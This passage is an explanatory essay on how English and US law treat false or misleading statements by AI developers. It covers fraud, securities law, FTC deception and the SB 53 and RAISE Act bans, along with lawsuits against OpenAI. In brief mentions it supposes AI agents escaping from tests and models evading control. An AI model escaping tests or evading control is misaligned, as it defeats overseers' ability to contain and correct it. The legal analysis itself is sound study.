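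Whether the right to revise made the original promise honest depends on what Anthropic led people to expect. A clause about amendments gives fair warning to a lawyer who reads the whole document, but little to an employee who joined, or a legislator who put off writing a rule, because they had heard that Anthropic would stop if its models became too dangerous. An executive who advertises the commitment therefore ought to mention the right to revise it at the same time. If she talks only about the commitment and points to the clause after the company has changed its mind, she has misled people, even though the document was accurate.

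By this standard, Anthropic's conduct in 2026 was more honest than its critics sometimes admit. It published the new text, acknowledged that the commitment had changed and gave reasons that people could dispute. OpenAI could have done the same in 2024 by telling the senators that it no longer planned to give superintelligence alignment a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Instead, it told them that it had always meant the pledge more broadly, which the wording of its own announcement makes doubtful.

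## How the law treats false statements that are not lies

OpenAI may have misled senators when it told them that it had always meant its computing pledge broadly. Whether a misleading statement is unlawful depends largely on what a plaintiff has to prove about the speaker's state of mind. Promissory fraud is one of the harder claims to prove, but a state can sue a company for misleading consumers even if everyone at the company believed what it said.

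### Careless whether it is true

English fraud law still rests on *Derry v Peek*, an 1889 House of Lords case about a tramway company. The company could use steam power only if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented, but the directors' prospectus left out that condition. The Board later refused consent, except for certain stretches of line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit.

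Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He thought the third case was an instance of the second, because someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. A speaker who believes the statement does not commit fraud, even if her reasons are poor.

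The outcome therefore depended on what each director had believed. Wilde, a barrister, knew that the Board had to consent but thought it practically had, since it had seen the plans and raised no objection. Moore relied on the company's solicitors, who had told the directors that everything was in order. Peek's lawyers argued that Derry had never bothered to consider whether the statement was true, which would have made him liable. Lord Herschell had some reason to be suspicious, because all the directors except Wilde had taken money from the company's promoters. But the trial judge had watched the directors testify and believed them, and the Lords accepted his finding.

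Frankfurt's bullshitter fits Lord Herschell's third category almost exactly. She is "reckless" in his sense even if she never thought about the night runs, whereas under the *Model Penal Code* a reckless person must be aware of a risk. But not all bullshit is fraud, because bullshit can be true and fraud requires a false statement, as well as a victim who relied on it and lost something. Some Canadian judges have also required proof of an intention to deceive, and the bullshitter might escape liability under that rule because she may have no wish to deceive anyone about the facts. Hoyano argues in *Lies, Recklessness and Deception* that these judges are mistaken on both precedent and policy. Lord Herschell's opinion gives Hoyano some support, since he considered the speaker's motive irrelevant once fraud was proved.

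He also considered a willfully blind person, one who had shut his eyes to the facts or "purposely abstained from inquiring into them", just as fraudulent as a liar. An executive who left the test records unread because she feared what they contained could therefore be liable for deceit, although she might escape liability under *Global-Tech* if she had taken no active step to avoid learning it. If she speaks through her company, she may be liable along with it. According to the *Harris Society Lecture* (2025), an English director who dishonestly authorizes a company's false statement can be personally liable in deceit.

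Culpable ignorance is compatible with sincere belief, so it does not amount to fraud. Lord Herschell reached that conclusion with some reluctance. He thought there was much to be said for making directors liable when they took too little care over a prospectus, but that only Parliament could do it. Parliament soon imposed that liability in the Directors Liability Act 1890, as LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* notes.

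### What the defendant really thought

A company accused of making a false statement often argues later that its words could have an innocent meaning. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) limits that defense under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for payment to the federal government. Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programs. They reported their full retail prices, even though they had offered customers discounts for years. The plaintiffs said the chains had thought the discounted prices were the usual ones and had tried to hide them from regulators.

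An appeals court ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the test is what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, not what someone else might have believed or what its lawyers thought of afterward.

Suppose the imaginary AI company sells a model to a federal agency and, to get paid, certifies that it tests "under constant supervision". Its lawyers later argue that software supervised the night runs. That might be a reasonable reading of the phrase, but it would not protect the company if the executive who signed the certificate had taken it to mean that a person was watching.

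The Court recognized three guilty states of mind under the act: actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Its definition of deliberate ignorance is looser than the one in *Global-Tech*. The defendant need only be aware of a "substantial risk", rather than a high probability, that her statement is false, and intentionally avoid checking. Choosing not to open a report could be enough. The act covers only claims on government money, so it would not apply to an interview or a blog post.

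### Misleading investors

American securities law has its own version of fraud, under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. An investor must prove scienter, which here means that the speaker knew her statement was false or was at least reckless about it. Ordinary carelessness does not count as recklessness, which courts usually define as an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the speaker either knew of the danger of misleading investors or must have known because it was so obvious.

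The investor also has to describe convincing evidence before he can demand the company's internal documents. Since 1995 Congress has required complaints to state facts that support a strong inference of scienter, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. A plaintiff who suspects that an AI executive never cared whether her assurances were true may therefore need a whistleblower or a leaked email to get those documents.

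Investors can lose even when they prove recklessness. In August 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added "Funding secured." Investors sued. Before the trial, the judge ruled that the claim about funding was false and that Musk had made it recklessly. The jury still found him not liable in 2023. The investors also had to prove, among other things, that the false statements mattered to investors and caused their losses.

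### Forecasts and boasts

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995. In a private lawsuit, a public company is generally not liable for a forward-looking statement if the company labeled it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without the warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The protection also covers statements about management's plans, so it can apply to some promises.

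This rule protects bullshitters. If a chief executive announces that her next model will need no human supervision, without having thought about whether it will, she does not know that her forecast is false. She would be reckless, but recklessness is not enough to make her liable for a forecast. One reason for the rule is that companies might otherwise say nothing about their plans, for fear of being sued whenever one failed.

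The warnings must be genuine, though. Facebook warned in its annual report that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Investors allege that it already knew Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let their claim go ahead, because a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it already has. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the question. By the same reasoning, an AI company could mislead investors by warning that its agents "may" escape from a test if some of them already had.

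Courts also tend to excuse puffery, which is praise too vague or too obviously promotional for a reasonable person to rely on. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would usually qualify. One could object that companies would not pay people to write such sentences if nobody believed them. A better defense of the rule is that a court cannot easily decide whether such a sentence is true.

A statement can lose the legal protection given to puffery if it includes a word precise enough to check. California alleges that OpenAI promised to run tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". OpenAI might argue that "strict control" is puffery, but a court can determine whether oversight was constant.

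### Sincere opinions with nothing behind them

An opinion can mislead people even if the speaker sincerely holds it. Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, said in its registration statement, the document it filed to sell shares, that it believed its contracts complied with the law. Investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for a false or misleading registration statement without proof of scienter. The investors did not dispute that Omnicare had believed what it said.

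Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, which Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* quotes, holds that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a reasonable investor may take a company's opinion to imply something about how the company formed it. If, "without having consulted a lawyer", a company said it believed it was obeying the law, the statement could mislead investors, who would expect some legal inquiry behind it and expect it to fit the information the company had.

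Under the ruling, an opinion is not misleading just because the company knew of some fact on the other side, since people often form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. Investors must also read the opinion together with any caveats. To sue over it, they have to identify specific facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that the company left out, which Kagan called "no small task for an investor". A company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or how tentative it is.

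Suppose a registration statement says "We believe our testing is adequate", and the chief executive sincerely thinks so, but nobody has reviewed the testing since the company doubled in size. Under *Derry* she has not committed fraud. Under *Omnicare* the company might be liable, because investors would expect someone to have checked. If she has no opinion about the testing, the case against the company is stronger, because "we believe" is then untrue.

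In 2017 the Ninth Circuit applied the same analysis to opinions in fraud cases under section 10(b). In those cases the investor must also prove scienter, so the claim is much harder to win against an executive who was merely careless.

### Rules that need no guilty mind

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal consumer protection law, set out its test for deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. The FTC explained in a later statement that "material" means it would probably affect what consumers do about a product. Neither part of the test refers to what the company believed.

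California's unfair competition law forbids "fraudulent" business practices, but courts have read the word to cover anything likely to deceive the public, even by accident. The honestly mistaken executive could therefore put her company in breach by publishing her claim of constant supervision on its website, because the supervisor was actually signing in and going home.

That may seem unfair to her, but much of what the state can ask for is an order to correct the website, and such an order does not imply that anyone was wicked. State of mind matters again when someone has to pay. A California judge considers willfulness, among other things, when setting a penalty. The FTC can seek an order against an executive who took part in a deceptive practice or had the power to control it, but before making him repay consumers, courts have also required proof that he knew of the deception, was recklessly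 indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out.

### What frontier developers may not say

California and New York have both written rules specifically for statements about the most serious dangers of AI. California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids two kinds of statement:

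- A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its models pose, or about "its management of catastrophic risk".
- A large frontier developer may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", meaning the safety plan that the law requires it to publish.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

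The definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, make these bans narrower than they look. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A false assurance that a chatbot is safe for lonely teenagers would normally fall outside the law, even if many were harmed, because the harm would occur in separate incidents.

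New York's RAISE Act copies both bans and the exception almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, but they do not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version she signed in December 2025 forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the act, as the National Law Review reported. The amended version covers statements made anywhere and does not require knowledge.

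The exception protects a developer only if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. Liars and the willfully blind do not speak in good faith, and a bullshitter could hardly claim to, since she never tried to get it right. A culpably ignorant executive may have been sincere, but her statement was probably not reasonable if she had skipped the report that contradicted it. Only the honestly mistaken speaker is clearly protected. These two statutes therefore excuse honest belief only in the strong sense, whereas Lord Herschell excused it even in the weak sense.

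If the testing concerned a catastrophic risk, Hugo's company could also have broken the bans when he carefully described an afternoon of testing as a "multistage safety evaluation". His words were true, but the bans cover misleading statements as well as false ones.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue under its statute. In both states the penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing them. Neither statute specifies when a chief executive's remark in an interview counts as the company's statement, or who has to prove good faith.

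According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added the exception while considering the bill and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The exception does not cover broken commitments, so a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can be fined even if it wrote the framework sincerely. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules bind companies to safety promises that a court might otherwise consider too vague or too easy to revoke.

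A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers cannot stay completely silent, because the law requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. But the objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. A candid executive should be able to rely on the exception, though a cautious lawyer may still advise her against relying on it.

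### The states and the FTC

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They say the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product.

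Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, went further in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). She said that OpenAI was hurting children and that "they are lying to Iowans". To prove a lie, she would have to show that someone at OpenAI believed its assurances were false. State consumer protection laws generally don't require proof of that belief, so Iowa could win its case without proving that OpenAI lied.

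OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. Courts often treat phrases like "industry-leading" as puffery. OpenAI also mentioned parental controls and break reminders, which can be checked. These may help show that the company took care, but they do not show whether its earlier descriptions of ChatGPT were accurate.

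Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, also names Altman. The state accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. If the evidence of knowledge falls short, Florida can still argue that OpenAI should have known, or that it is liable whatever it knew. No court has decided whether any of these states is right.

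The FTC is still gathering evidence and has not charged OpenAI or Anthropic with deception. It sent both companies civil subpoenas on the day the eight states sued, as Curi (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Curi's source said that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Investigators can use these to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff had reported by then. The source also said that the agency planned to make top executives testify, which could help it establish what they knew.

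### When a lab sells shares to the public

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Securities fraud law already applied to it, because section 10(b) covers private share sales too. But a public offering adds stricter rules and many more people who can sue.

The first addition is section 11, which applies to the registration statement. If that document contains a material falsehood or misleading omission when it takes effect, the company is liable to investors who bought the shares, even if nobody was at fault. The company's directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the document was accurate. Lord Herschell wanted Parliament to make roughly this rule for directors. If Anthropic's registration statement misdescribed its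 safety testing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have to show in his defence what he did to check the description, as well as that he believed it.

The 1995 protection for forecasts does not cover a company's first public offering. Courts can still consider warnings printed alongside a forecast, however, so a company has a reason to warn about everything. Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe helps investors if the danger lies ahead, but it would not excuse the company for omitting a serious incident that had already happened.

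Once the shares are trading, an executive's remarks outside the official documents become riskier as well. Fraud plaintiffs ordinarily must show that they relied on the false statement. But when shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that buyers relied on the price and that the price reflected the company's public statements. A false assurance on a podcast could therefore lead to a lawsuit on behalf of thousands of investors who never heard it. The plaintiffs would still have to prove scienter and show that the assurance affected the price.

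The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must also certify its annual and quarterly reports and vouch for the procedures that are supposed to bring them material information. An executive who told her deputy to stop sending her test records might have to explain a second false statement, about how information reaches her.

These lawsuits may matter more at Anthropic than at most public companies, because its public shareholders could hardly vote out a chief executive who misled them. Fortune reported that the company's filing gives them almost no control. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so a hospital that bought a model because of a false safety assurance would have to use one of the other rules.

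### Six statements under five rules

The table shows when each kind of false or misleading statement could lead to liability, assuming the plaintiff proved the other parts of the claim. The section 11 column applies only to statements in a registration statement, and the last column only to statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's safety framework.

| Statement | Deceit (*Derry*) | Securities fraud | Section 11 | FTC and California consumer law | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 |
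|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: "We test only under constant supervision" | She did not honestly believe it | She knew it was false or was reckless | Whatever she believed | Whatever she believed | Unless she spoke in good faith and reasonably |
| Opinion: "We believe our testing is safe enough" | She did not hold it | She did not hold it, or knowingly or recklessly hid how little supported it | She did not hold it, or it implied an inquiry nobody had made | It implied support that the company lacked | The same exception |
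| Forecast: "Our next model will need no supervision" | She did not believe it | She actually knew it was false, and proper warnings may protect her even then | As for an opinion, with no special protection in a first offering | The company had no reasonable basis for it | The same exception |
| Promise: "We will never run a test unsupervised" | She did not intend to keep it | She did not intend to keep it, though it may count as a forecast | The company did not intend to keep it, or hid a serious obstacle | It was likely to mislead customers about what they would get | The same exception, but breaking a published framework is a separate violation |
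| Denial: "I had no idea the tests ran unsupervised" | She did know | She did know, and it mattered to investors | She did know, and it mattered to investors | It was likely to affect what customers did | The same exception |
| Boast: "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Rarely | Rarely, as puffery | Rarely, as puffery | Rarely, as puffery | Rarely, since it is too vague to be materially false |
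| **Who is liable** | The speaker, and usually the company | The company, and whoever had final authority over the statement | The company, and also its directors, signing executives and banks unless they investigated reasonably | The company, and executives who took part in the deception or controlled it | The developer, with fines only for large ones |
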